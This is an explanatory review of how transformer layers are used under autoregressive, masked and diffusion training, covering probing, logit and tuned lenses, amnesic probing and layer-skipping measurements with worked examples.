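# Measuring How Transformers Use Their Layers Under Autoregressive, Masked and Diffusion Training

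## What depth usage means and how the three training objectives differ

A transformer is a neural network that passes its input through a stack of layers, each with the same structure but its own weights. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and so are many protein models. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers. *Depth usage* is how a model's useful computation is distributed across its layers. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), a study of 26 protein models, describes a common pattern called *depth inefficiency*, in which a subset of layers performs most of the computation that matters for a task while the rest mainly make small refinements.

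Depth usage matters partly because every layer adds computing time for every token. It also matters because a transformer has no loop inside a single pass, so the number of layers limits how many computing steps can follow one another before a prediction. Deeper models generally perform better, but Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, point out that a deeper model might either build more complex results out of earlier ones or spread the same computation more thinly over more layers.

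They studied models trained to predict the next token. Transformers trained in other ways may or may not divide computation between their layers differently.

### Layers and the residual stream

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens as input. Tokens are units from a fixed vocabulary, usually words or fragments of words in text, and single amino acids in proteins. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers in a large model. Every layer then adds to the vector at each token position, and this running vector is called the *residual stream*.

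A layer has two sublayers, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network). Attention moves information between positions. At each position, it takes a weighted average of vectors computed from that position and the others, with large weights for positions whose "key" vectors match the current position's "query" vector. The MLP then processes each position separately, so one token can influence the prediction at another only through attention.

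Write h(l) for the stream as it enters layer l. Csordás and colleagues give the layer's computation in a form equivalent to this:

a(l) = Attention(Norm(h(l)))

m(l) = MLP(Norm(h(l) + a(l)))

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

The sum a(l) + m(l) is the *layer update*, so the whole rule shortens to h(l+1) = h(l) + update(l), and subtracting the stream before the layer from the stream after it recovers the update. Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. It sits in front of each sublayer and leaves the stream itself alone, an arrangement with the name pre-layer normalisation. After the last layer, L, the output head normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by a matrix W, which yields one score (a logit) for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

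p = softmax(Norm(h(L+1)) · W)

Because the rule is additive, leaving out a layer is a well-defined operation. Without update(l), the next layer still receives a vector of the right format with most of its usual content.

The additive rule also makes the stream grow. Suppose the embedding and every update had length 1 and pointed in unrelated directions. The stream would be about 10 units long just before the hundredth update, so that update could turn it only slightly. A model can learn to compensate with larger weights in its late layers, but as Csordás and colleagues note, most training runs use weight decay, a penalty that discourages large weights. Late layers may therefore make small relative changes for a reason unrelated to what the model learned to predict.

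### Three meanings of "used"

The claim that a model uses layer 20 might mean that an observer can read some piece of information from the stream at that layer, that the model's output depends on the layer, or that later layers build on what it wrote. These claims need different tests, because one can be true when another is false.

Researchers usually test readability with a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to predict a chosen property from one layer's activations. To test whether the output depends on a layer, they skip the layer and compare the model's outputs with and without it. To test whether later layers build on it, they make the same comparison on those layers' updates.

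Take an invented model with four layers that has to continue "The keys to the cabinet". Setting normalisation aside, suppose the layers do the following at the last position:

- Layer 1 writes into the stream that the subject is plural.
- Layer 2 writes how many words have gone by, and nothing downstream responds to it.
- Layer 3 adds a fixed push toward present-tense verbs, which goes straight to the output head.
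- Layer 4 takes the plural signal and raises the scores of "are" and "were".

A probe after layer 2 would recover the word count perfectly, yet skipping layer 2 would leave the output unchanged. Skipping layer 3 would change the output by making "were" more likely relative to "are", but layer 4 would compute the same update. Only layer 1 passes every test, because skipping it changes both layer 4's update and the output. The probe after layer 2 would also find the plural signal, although layer 2 did not contribute to it. The residual stream carries information forward, so what a probe reads after one layer may come from an earlier one.

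Real networks show the same gap. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models on strings of nested brackets, where the right closing bracket depends on which opening bracket is still unmatched. Probes could predict nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of about 0.67 between predicted and true depth on the harder versions of the task. When the researchers deleted the directions that the probe relied on, accuracy on widely separated bracket pairs did not drop. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket cut the same accuracy by 96.7 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by 1.4 points.

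Sharma and colleagues also intervened on the queries and keys inside attention, and found that the directions encoding nesting depth helped choose the link. A later computation apparently used information that the output did not need. These are tiny models with one attention head per layer, and the task depends on retrieving a single token, so the size of the gap may not carry over to large models, though the gap itself probably does. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe found the correct answer in the final layer on 74% of trials where the model had just given a wrong one.

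### The three objectives

A training objective is a number that training is designed to reduce. All three objectives here are based on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Cross-entropy is 0 when that probability is 1, about 0.69 when it is one half, and grows without limit as it approaches zero. The objectives differ in which tokens they count and what information the model has when predicting them.

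An *autoregressive model* learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. For a sequence x(1), …, x(T), the loss is

−(1/T) · Σ log p(x(t) | x(1), …, x(t−1)), summed over every position t.

This requires *causal attention*, in which no position can draw on a later one. *Esoteric Language Models* (2025) writes attention as softmax(QKᵀ/√d + A)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, the keys and the vectors to average, d is their width, and A is a table with one entry per pair of positions. An entry of 0 lets one position draw on the other, while an entry of minus infinity, used for all later positions, gives the pair a weight of zero. This prevents the network from copying each answer from its own input, so one pass over a text yields a valid training signal at every position.

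A *masked model* learns to recover hidden tokens from the context on both sides. The best-known example is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, give the standard recipe: select 15% of the tokens at random, replace 80% of those with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and leave the last 10% as they were. With M for the set of selected positions and z for the altered sequence, the loss is

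−(1/|M|) · Σ log p(x(i) | z), summed over positions i in M.

Attention runs in both directions, which is harmless here because the mask token has already removed most of the answers.

A *diffusion model* for text, in its most common form, learns the same task at every level of difficulty. Training draws a masking rate r uniformly between 0 and 1 for each sequence and hides each token with probability r. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, write the loss for one sequence as

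−(1/T) · (1/r) · Σ log p(x(i) | z), summed over the masked positions i,

which training averages over many draws of r. To generate text, the model starts from a sequence made entirely of mask tokens, predicts all of them, keeps some of the predictions, and repeats until no mask remains.

The table applies the three objectives to the sentence "The river froze over last night", counting each word as one token. ▢ is the mask token. The diffusion examples are random draws in which the fraction of masked tokens happens to equal the masking rate.

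| Objective | Input | Tokens to predict | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | The river froze over last | river, froze, over, last, night (each from the words before it) | equal |
| Masked, 15% | The river ▢ over last night | froze | equal |
| Diffusion, r = 1/6 | The river froze over last ▢ | night | 6 |
| Diffusion, r = 1/2 | ▢ river ▢ over last ▢ | The, froze, night | 2 |
| Diffusion, r = 5/6 | ▢ ▢ ▢ over ▢ ▢ | The, river, froze, last, night | 1.2 |

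The factor 1/r stops heavily masked sentences from dominating the loss merely because they have more masked tokens. In a six-token sentence, one masked token at weight 6, three at weight 2 and five at weight 1.2 all give a total weight of 6. Averaging over all values of r makes this balance exact, so the cases with one to six masked tokens contribute equally, each through its average loss per masked token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) divides by the number of masked tokens instead of r, which gives the same objective up to a constant factor when the masking rate is drawn uniformly.

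### Two close relatives and one more distant one

Masked and diffusion training are nearly the same procedure, except that diffusion training masks a random fraction of the tokens. In diffusion generally, a model learns to undo gradual corruption of its data. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2024) used masking as the corruption and showed that the resulting objective simplifies to a weighted average of ordinary masked-model losses. Because the masking rate is random, this average is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the whole sentence, so the model defines a proper distribution over text and can be sampled from. A model trained only on inputs with 15% of the tokens masked has never been trained to predict tokens when all of them are masked, as they are when generation begins.

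Unlike masked and diffusion training, autoregressive training uses causal attention. It also predicts each token from the position before it, whereas masked and diffusion models usually predict a token from its own position, and it applies the loss to every token, not just to hidden ones. A GPT-style model and a diffusion model therefore differ in attention pattern as well as objective, and either could cause a difference in depth usage.

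The training objective and the attention pattern can be separated. *WeDLM* (2025) trains a masked-diffusion model under causal attention by placing the visible tokens before the masked ones in the attention order. Steerling-8B, built by Madsen and colleagues, is also a diffusion model, with a mask that is causal across blocks but allows attention in both directions within each block. *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (2025) studies this separation directly. Most well-known models, however, pair each objective with its usual attention pattern.

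Diffusion models can also corrupt text without masking it. *Uniform-state* diffusion replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary, so nothing in the input marks which positions are wrong. In *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) report that masked models tend to train faster and predict better, while uniform-state models correct their own errors more easily and sample faster.

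### Diffusion language models in late 2026

Most language models are still autoregressive (Dieleman, 2026, *Continuous diffusion language models*), but diffusion has moved from small prototypes to commercial products. Its main attraction is speed, since a diffusion model can fill in many tokens per pass. In June, *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) announced an open uniform-state model from Google. The model refines blocks of 256 tokens and produces about 1,500 tokens a second on a single Nvidia H100 chip, according to *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026). In October, the company Inception released Mercury 3. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that it outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 while running four to eight times faster, though those two are fast, inexpensive models and not their makers' strongest. Kuleshov and colleagues wrote the same month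 that nobody had yet scaled text diffusion to the parameters, data and computing power of the leading autoregressive models.

For studying layers, a diffusion model's origin matters more than its speed. A *native* diffusion model is trained from random weights, while an *adapted* one starts from a finished autoregressive model. *BYOD* (2026) uses a lightweight conversion that makes the attention in existing models such as Llama and Qwen bidirectional and trains small add-on weight matrices with the masked-diffusion loss. DiffusionGemma was also adapted from an existing model, Gemma 4, using less than a tenth of the tokens in the original training budget.

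LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B appear together repeatedly in the research. LLaDA is native, while Dream was adapted from the autoregressive model Qwen2.5-7B. An adapted model may keep using its layers as the original model did, and *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason Dream's layers closely resemble Qwen's. Evidence about the effects of diffusion training alone therefore has to come mainly from native models, which are few. In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) knew of only one trained at a scale comparable to standard autoregressive models, LLaDA-8B.

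### Why an objective might move computation between layers

According to Voita and colleagues, the vector at a token position must both support the prediction at that position and hold information that other positions need. They hypothesised that the training task shapes how the vector changes from layer to layer.

In an autoregressive model, nearly every position both predicts the next token and supplies context to later positions. The stream above "last", for example, starts out representing "last" and has to end up predicting "night". Masked diffusion splits these roles between positions. The loss is not computed at visible tokens, so their streams matter only insofar as masked positions attend to them, and the final layer's update at a visible position cannot affect the loss. A masked position starts with no information about its own token and has to collect it all from other positions.

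It is hard to predict how denoising a full sequence affects depth usage. Goel and colleagues suggest that it may encourage a model to combine information from the whole input early, leaving redundancy concentrated in the shallower layers. That is plausible, but a position that starts out empty might also give the early layers more to do. We cannot tell from the formulas which is right, and the growth of the residual stream is a reason to expect late layers to have weak effects under any objective.

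## Reading each layer with probes and output readouts

Reading the residual stream after every layer is the least compute-intensive way to study how a model uses its depth. Researchers either train a probe to recover a chosen property from the stream, such as the sentiment of a review, or convert the stream into a token prediction and compare it with the model's final one. Because neither method changes the model, they measure what information can be read from each layer, but not whether the model uses it.

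### How to run a linear probe

Suppose the property is whether a film review is positive or negative.

1. Collect reviews with known labels and set some aside for testing.
2. Run every review through the model and save the activations after each layer.
3. For each layer, train a separate classifier to predict the label from that layer's activations.
4. Measure each classifier's accuracy on the test reviews.
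5. Plot accuracy against depth.

A linear probe computes softmax(h·U + c), where h is the activation vector. Training adjusts U and c while the model's weights stay frozen.

The choice of vector h depends on the property being probed. Part of speech belongs to a single word, so the probe reads the vector at that word's position. Sentiment belongs to the whole text, so researchers usually average the vectors over all positions, which can obscure a signal present at only one position. In a diffusion model, the activations also depend on the masking rate, so the researcher has to choose a fixed rate.

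The size of the probe matters because a large neural network could work out the sentiment from the raw words by itself, and its accuracy would then tell us little about the layer. Information theory does not solve this problem, because every layer is a function of the input and so cannot contain more information about the label than the input does. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) compare this to encryption in *Conditional probing*. An encrypted document carries as much information about its topic as the plain text, but a reader without the key can't use it. A network can make a property easier to extract, but how easy it is depends on the family of probes. Researchers disagree about which family is right, but a comparison between layers or models needs to use the same one throughout.

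### Where in the layer to read

Most studies probe the residual stream at the end of each layer. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) compares that point with seven others inside the layer, including the output of each normalisation step, the output of attention, and the activations in the middle of the MLP. The comparison uses more than 144,000 probing evaluations.

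In 15 vision transformers tested on 18 image datasets, probing the MLP activations gave the best accuracy for 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, while probing the residual stream at the end of the layer was best for 5.9%. In nine language models, the best place to probe was almost always the normalised stream just before the MLP, at around 50% to 70% relative depth. For Qwen3 8B, average accuracy over 24 text classification tasks was 57.6% with the final layer's stream, 58.3% with the stream at 60% depth, and 61.1% with the normalised vector at that same depth.

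These gains do not necessarily mean that the stream lacks the information. The MLP activations usually have more dimensions than the stream, which gives a linear probe more features to use. Normalisation adds no information, but it probably stops a few positions with very large norms from dominating the average. Two depth curves are therefore comparable only if they are measured at the same place in the layer.

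Odonnat and colleagues also probed a vision model before and after fine-tuning it on the test task. When the images differed a lot from the pretraining data, probe accuracy before fine-tuning peaked in the middle layers. After fine-tuning, it rose steadily toward the last layer. So a peak in the middle is weak evidence that the later layers are idle, since they may be computing something that the training objective needs but the probe's task does not.

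### Checking what the probe's accuracy means

A probe for part of speech will score well on almost any layer, because most words have only one common part of speech and the residual stream still identifies the word. The simplest control is an *embedding baseline*, the accuracy of the same probe when trained on the token embeddings, before any layer has run. Only accuracy above this baseline can come from the layers.

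A *control task*, introduced by Hewitt and Liang in 2019, tests how much a probe can memorise. Researchers give each word an arbitrary label ("river" might always be class 3) and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels instead of the real ones. Probes often predict the arbitrary labels well. A probe is more informative if it does well on the real labels and badly on the arbitrary ones.

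Accuracy can also hide differences in how complicated a probe needs to be. Voita and Titov proposed *description-length probing* in 2020, which counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. If two layers both allow 95% accuracy but one requires a much more complicated probe, the description length is greater for that layer.

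*Conditional probing* deals with a flaw in the embedding baseline. Imagine a layer that encodes part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "run". Ambiguous words are a minority, so a probe on this layer would score below the embeddings, and subtracting the baseline would give a negative number. But the layer clearly contains something that the embeddings lack. Hewitt and colleagues therefore give the probe both vectors. With B for the embedding, h for the layer's activations and [ ; ] for joining two vectors end to end, the two measures are:

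baseline comparison = performance(h) − performance(B)

conditional probing = performance([B; h]) − performance([B; 0])

The correction can change a depth curve. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer masked model similar to BERT, the baseline comparison suggests that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that most of what fades was already in the embeddings, and that the part-of-speech information not available from the embeddings persists much deeper. The correction did not change the trend for named entities or sentiment.

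In ELMo, an older model with two recurrent layers rather than transformer layers, the baseline comparison gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, halving the apparent drop between layers.

### A worked example with four diffusion models

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) report sentiment-probe accuracies for LLaDA, Dream and two much smaller diffusion models, MDLM and SEDD. The two small models have the same architecture and training data, but SEDD uses a score-entropy loss instead of the usual masked-diffusion loss. The researchers ran the models on 2,000 film reviews with half of the tokens masked, using three random maskings of each review, and applied the probes to activations averaged over positions.

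Positive and negative reviews are equally common in the dataset, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The last column of the table shows how much of each model's best improvement over 50% came after layer 0.

| Model | Layers | Accuracy at layer 0 | Best accuracy | Gain in points | Share gained after layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 32 | 86.4% | 98.1% (layer 23) | 11.7 | 24% |
| Dream | 28 | 88.5% | 98.2% (layer 17) | 9.7 | 20% |
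| MDLM | 12 | 80.9% | 84.7% (layer 8) | 3.8 | 11% |
| SEDD | 12 | 81.5% | 83.2% (layer 11) | 1.7 | 5% |

Most of what these probes read is already available at the start. This is unsurprising for sentiment, since words like "awful" and "superb" reveal it, but it makes LLaDA's headline figure of 98% weak evidence of what its layers do. The layers of the 12-layer models are numbered 0 to 11, so layer 0 is apparently the output of the first layer and not the embeddings. The table therefore cannot separate the embeddings' contribution from the first layer's.

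Gains measured in accuracy points can also understate the later layers' contribution. LLaDA's error rate falls from 13.6% after the first layer to 1.9%, so the later layers remove about six in seven of the remaining errors. MDLM's error rate falls only from 19.1% to 15.3%.

Linear-probe accuracy for sentiment in SEDD falls to 77.8% at layer 4 and does not pass its starting point until layer 8. The early updates make sentiment harder for the probe to extract but do not erase it, because the later layers can only recover it from the residual stream. Comparing only the first and last layers would show a gain of 1.7 points and miss the fall and recovery, which are each larger than that.

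The exact location of the peaks means little. Dream scores 97.6% at layer 13, 98.2% at layer 17 and 98.0% at layers 20, 23 and 27, and with 2,000 reviews, the standard error of an accuracy near 98% is about 0.3 points. The peak also depends on the property being probed. When Zhou and colleagues probed for the topic of news articles instead, Dream peaked at layer 23 and LLaDA at layer 28.

### Turning a middle layer into a token prediction

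A probe requires the researcher to choose a property, while the *logit lens* uses the model's own task. It passes the residual stream from the middle of the network directly to the output head, skipping the remaining layers.

In the notation used earlier, the stream after the last layer equals the stream entering layer l plus all the remaining updates:

h(L+1) = h(l) + update(l) + … + update(L)

The logit lens sets those remaining updates to zero:

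q(l) = softmax(Norm(h(l)) · W)

This gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every layer. The method comes from a 2020 blog post by a writer using the name nostalgebraist, who found that in GPT-2 the predictions converge fairly steadily on the final answer.

The logit lens works much less well on other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens often just returns the input token for more than half of the layers. It is also biased, giving some tokens too much probability on average and others too little. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average distribution differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

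Belrose and colleagues give two reasons. The remaining updates are not zero on average, so the output head may rely on a constant contribution that the lens leaves out. Layers also represent the same thing in different directions of the stream, and the output head expects the directions of the last layer. Their *tuned lens* corrects for both with a vector b(l) and a matrix A(l), trained separately for each layer:

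q(l) = softmax(Norm(h(l) · A(l) + b(l)) · W)

Training starts with A(l) as the identity matrix, so the tuned lens begins as the logit lens. It then adjusts A(l) and b(l) to bring q(l) as close as possible to the model's final distribution. Because the target is the model's output rather than the true next token, training does little to teach the lens anything the model has not learned.

The choice of lens can greatly change how a model appears to use its depth. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) applied both lenses to the 12-layer GPT-2 Small and recorded how often the top-ranked token was the correct next token.

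| Read after | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Layer 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Layer 3 | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| Layer 6 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| Layer 9 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| Layer 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Halfway through the network, accuracy is 22% of its final value when measured with the logit lens and 42% when measured with the tuned lens. The model is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the readout. An output head that does not fit a layer underestimates how much information that layer contains.

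The output head can complicate readouts of diffusion models. In MDLM, it includes a normalisation step that depends on the masking rate. Zhou and colleagues found that multiplying the stream by the vocabulary matrix alone matched the final text at no more than about 8% of positions, at any layer or step. With the full output head, agreement reached 87%. For SEDD, the figures were 72% and 86%. They also report that LLaDA and Dream form their predictions abruptly, around layers 26 and 22 respectively, while the small models do so gradually. But they read the two large models only with the vocabulary matrix alone and no trained adapter, so part of that abruptness may come from the readout method.

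### Measuring distance from the final prediction

The usual measure of how far a layer is from the final prediction is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence). With p for the final distribution and q for the layer's, it is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · log(p(v)/q(v)), summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as q assigns less probability to tokens that are likely under p. *Top-k overlap*, a simpler measure, is the fraction of the k highest-ranked tokens that the two distributions share.

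Suppose the final distribution after "The keys to the cabinet" is 70% "are", 20% "were" and 10% "is". A middle layer gives "is" 50%, "are" 30% and "were" 20%. The divergence is 0.7·ln(0.7/0.3) + 0.2·ln(0.2/0.2) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.43. The top-1 overlap is 0, because the layer's top token is "is", and the top-2 overlap is one half. At a later layer with 60% "are", 25% "were" and 15% "is", the divergence is about 0.02 and both overlaps are 1. Any further layers might change the model's confidence without changing the top-1 overlap.

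At the last layer, the divergence is zero and the overlap is 100% by construction, because the lens then compares the model's output with itself. The divergence would fall to zero there even in a model with bad predictions or random weights, so that drop is not a finding. Models can differ in the shape of the curve before the last layer. *From Words to Amino Acids* uses the tuned lens with both measures to compare protein models in this way.

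Zhou and colleagues use a different reference for their diffusion models, the text the model has produced by the end of generation. The last layer's prediction need not match this text, and in MDLM at the first denoising step it does so at only 3.6% of positions. Visible and masked positions also have to be measured separately, because the answer at a visible position is already in the input. By the middle layers, MDLM's readout is right at more than 80% of visible positions.

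Even a well-trained lens needs careful interpretation. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four autoregressive models and found that early predictions are mostly very common tokens. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the final output. They conclude that models begin with a statistical guess and refine it.

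Another possible explanation is that early layers contain almost no information about the next token. A lens trained to minimise divergence would then do best by returning the average token frequencies, whether or not the model is "guessing" anything. Gupta and colleagues tested for bias towards common tokens by retraining the lens with 1,000 times fewer updates from the most common token, which still dominated the early layers. This result makes an artefact of training frequency less likely, but it is equally consistent with early layers containing little information about the next token.

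In the tuned lens readouts, Pythia-6.9B appeared to narrow its prediction to the valid options of a multiple-choice question before choosing between them. They tested this by copying activations from a sentiment question into a question with the options A to D. After copying at an early layer, the model still answered with one of the four letters, but at later layers it answered "positive" or "negative". The switch came at about the layer expected from the lens readouts.

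### Scoring early exits

Researchers can also use a lens to score each layer on a task, which is called *early-exit scoring*. They stop the model at layer l and compare the lens's prediction with the correct answer. Unlike divergence, the score has no fixed value at the last layer, and a late layer can lower it. *From Words to Amino Acids* scores protein models layer by layer on a standard benchmark of mutation effects.

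Some studies instead count how often the early prediction matches the model's final prediction. Gupta and colleagues found that the top prediction at layer 10 was almost twice as likely to match the final prediction when the final prediction was a function word or punctuation mark as when it was a noun, verb or adjective. The average match rate over all tokens therefore depends partly on how many function words and punctuation marks the text contains.

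Whether a layer appears to help or hurt predictions can also depend on the scoring rule. Balogh compared GPT-2 Small's predictions before and after its last MLP on about 78,000 tokens, selected because a set of neurons indicated predictable text. The MLP improved accuracy, moving the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of it 3,530 times, but it lowered the average probability of the correct token by 0.02.

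### Readable information that the model does not use

Lenses, like probes, don't reliably show which information the model uses. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may overwrite a token that the logit lens ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

*Amnesic probing* tests whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations and checking how the predictions change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied it to BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until none did better than always choosing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

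With the words visible in the input, deleting part-of-speech information from the final layer cut BERT's word accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while the random control left it at 89.7%. A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always choosing the more common label, but deleting this information only changed word accuracy from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had essentially no correlation with the effect of deletion, though six is a small sample.

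When the word itself was masked, as in most of BERT's training, deleting the start of phrases lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for the control, so there may be a slight effect in that setting.

The larger effects shrank when tests were repeated with more precise methods. To delete grammatical relations, the original procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations, which would do damage whatever property was targeted. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests with two methods that removed only 41 directions for the same property. Word accuracy then fell to 79% or 87%, depending on the method, compared with 9% when they reran the original procedure. For part of speech, it fell to 87% or 90% with the new methods. These drops were still larger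 than those from removing random directions, so BERT seems to use both properties, but much less than the first results suggested.

They did not repeat the phrase-boundary tests. But removing too much would make a property look more important than it is, so this flaw cannot explain why deleting phrase boundaries had no effect.

Elazar and colleagues also deleted properties at earlier layers. With masked words, deleting phrase boundaries did the most harm in the middle layers, around 5 to 7. Phrase boundaries may stay readable at the end simply because nothing removed them from the residual stream. Part of speech was easiest to read in the last layers, but deleting it did the most harm around layer 3 and again at layer 12. In both cases, relying on probe accuracy would have misidentified the layers where deletion mattered most.

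The layers where probes read sentiment best are not always the layers where changing the activations affects it most. Zhou and colleagues pushed the activations of two diffusion models, MDLM and SEDD, toward positive or negative sentiment during generation and measured the difference in the share of positive texts. In MDLM, the difference was 74 percentage points when they pushed at layers 5 to 7 and 60 points at layers 9 to 11, although probes read sentiment slightly better at the later layers. In SEDD, it was 91 points at layers 8 to 10 and only 39 at layers 5 to 7, so the more readable layers were also the more effective ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training loss, since the models share their architecture and data, but they compared only one pair of small models.

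## Skipping layers and tracing the effect

Skipping a layer tests whether the model depends on that layer's output, which probes and lenses do not establish. The usual protocol comes from Csordás and colleagues, and *From Words to Amino Acids* applies it to protein models with small changes.

### The protocol

1. Run a prompt through the model and record the residual stream h(l) as it enters each layer.
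2. Run the same prompt again without layer s, by setting h′(s+1) = h′(s). Every later layer runs as usual, but on the altered stream.
3. For each layer l after s, compute its update in both runs and the relative change between them.
4. Compare the output probabilities of the two runs, y and y′.
5. Repeat this for every layer and several prompts, and keep the largest value over all positions and prompts.

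The two measures are:

propagated effect of s on l = ‖update(l) − update′(l)‖ / ‖update(l)‖

output change = ‖y − y′‖

Here ‖ ‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. A propagated effect of 0 means layer l computed the same update as before, and 1 means the update changed by as much as its own length. The propagated effect has no upper limit, but the output change is at most about 1.41, which happens when all the probability moves from one token to another.

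The result is a grid with one value for each pair of layers, or 3,160 values for an 80-layer model. Computing the grid takes 81 runs per prompt and no training. Csordás and colleagues used only ten school maths problems for most of their grids.

### A four-layer example

Suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 1, with no normalisation. Each layer adds c times its input to the stream, where c is 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 for layers 1 to 4.

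| Layer skipped | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 | Update 4 | Final stream | Change in later updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.165 | 3.465 | |
| 1 | skipped | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.0825 | 1.7325 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | skipped | 0.2 | 0.11 | 2.31 | 33% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | skipped | 0.15 | 3.15 | 9% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | skipped | 3.3 | 0 (no later layers) |

Skipping a layer divides everything after it by 1 + c, so the relative change is c/(1 + c). Layers 1 and 2 both add 1 to the stream, but skipping layer 2 has a smaller effect because the stream entering it is already twice as long. Late layers in a real model can score low for the same reason.

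Layer 4 has a propagated effect of zero only because no layers follow it. Skipping it still lowers the final stream by 5%, so the protocol also measures the output.

Real layers normalise their input, which removes differences in length. If the stream were a single number, later layers would therefore receive the same input whether or not layer s had run, and every propagated effect would be zero. A real stream has many dimensions, so removing an update usually changes the vector's direction as well as its length, and only the change in direction can affect later updates.

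### Variants of the protocol

The basic version measures both how a missing update alters the rest of the stream at its own position and how attention can carry that change to other positions. To isolate the effect on other positions, Csordás and colleagues pick a random position in the text, skip the layer only up to that position, and measure only after it. A layer that only adjusts the prediction at its own position then scores close to zero, as most layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B did. The last layer must score zero, even when the effect is measured on the output, because no attention follows it. Models with attention in both directions have no equivalent of "later" positions, so *From Words to Amino Acids* measures the effect at held-out positions instead.

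A *local* variant tests whether layer l reads what layer s wrote without any layers in between passing the change on. It subtracts the recorded update of layer s from the input of layer l, and leaves the rest of that input as it was:

local input to layer l = h(l) − update(s)

The formula in Csordás and colleagues subtracts h(s), the whole stream, but their description refers to the layer's contribution, which is all that *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) subtracts. In the four-layer example, the propagated effect of layer 1 is 50% on every later layer. Its local effect is also 50% on layer 2, but it falls to 33% on layer 3 and 30% on layer 4 because those layers still receive the other updates in their original form.

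*Residual erasure* measures how deep into the network a particular token still matters. After a chosen layer, it replaces the whole residual stream at one position with an average over many texts and positions, leaves the other positions unchanged, and measures how the probabilities of the answer change. For example, in "The keys to the cabinet", erasing "keys" after layer 10 might make "are" much less likely, while erasing it after layer 30 has no effect. This would mean that by layer 30 the prediction no longer depends on the stream at "keys", probably because attention has already copied the plural signal to other positions. Unlike layer skipping, which removes one layer's contribution, erasure removes everything that the embedding and all layers so far have put at that position.

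### Choices that change the result

Csordás and colleagues take the maximum effect rather than the mean because some late layers might matter only in rare cases that need deep computation. If a layer changes later updates by 90% at one position in a thousand and by 1% at the rest, its maximum is 0.9 and its mean is about 0.01. A layer with an effect of 10% everywhere scores 0.1 on both, so the two summaries rank these layers in opposite orders. The maximum also tends to rise as researchers add more text, and a single odd token can determine it. Two models' maxima are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of positions and prompts.

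Both Csordás and colleagues and *From Words to Amino Acids* chose the norm of the output change over the KL divergence because it made clearer plots. The norm responds mostly to probability moving between likely tokens, while the divergence also rises sharply when a possible token becomes nearly impossible. Suppose the intact model gives three tokens 70%, 25% and 5%. Skipping layer A changes this to 60%, 35% and 5%, while skipping layer B changes it to 74.95%, 25% and 0.05%. The norm is 0.14 for A and 0.07 for B, but the divergence is 0.02 for A and 0.18 for B.

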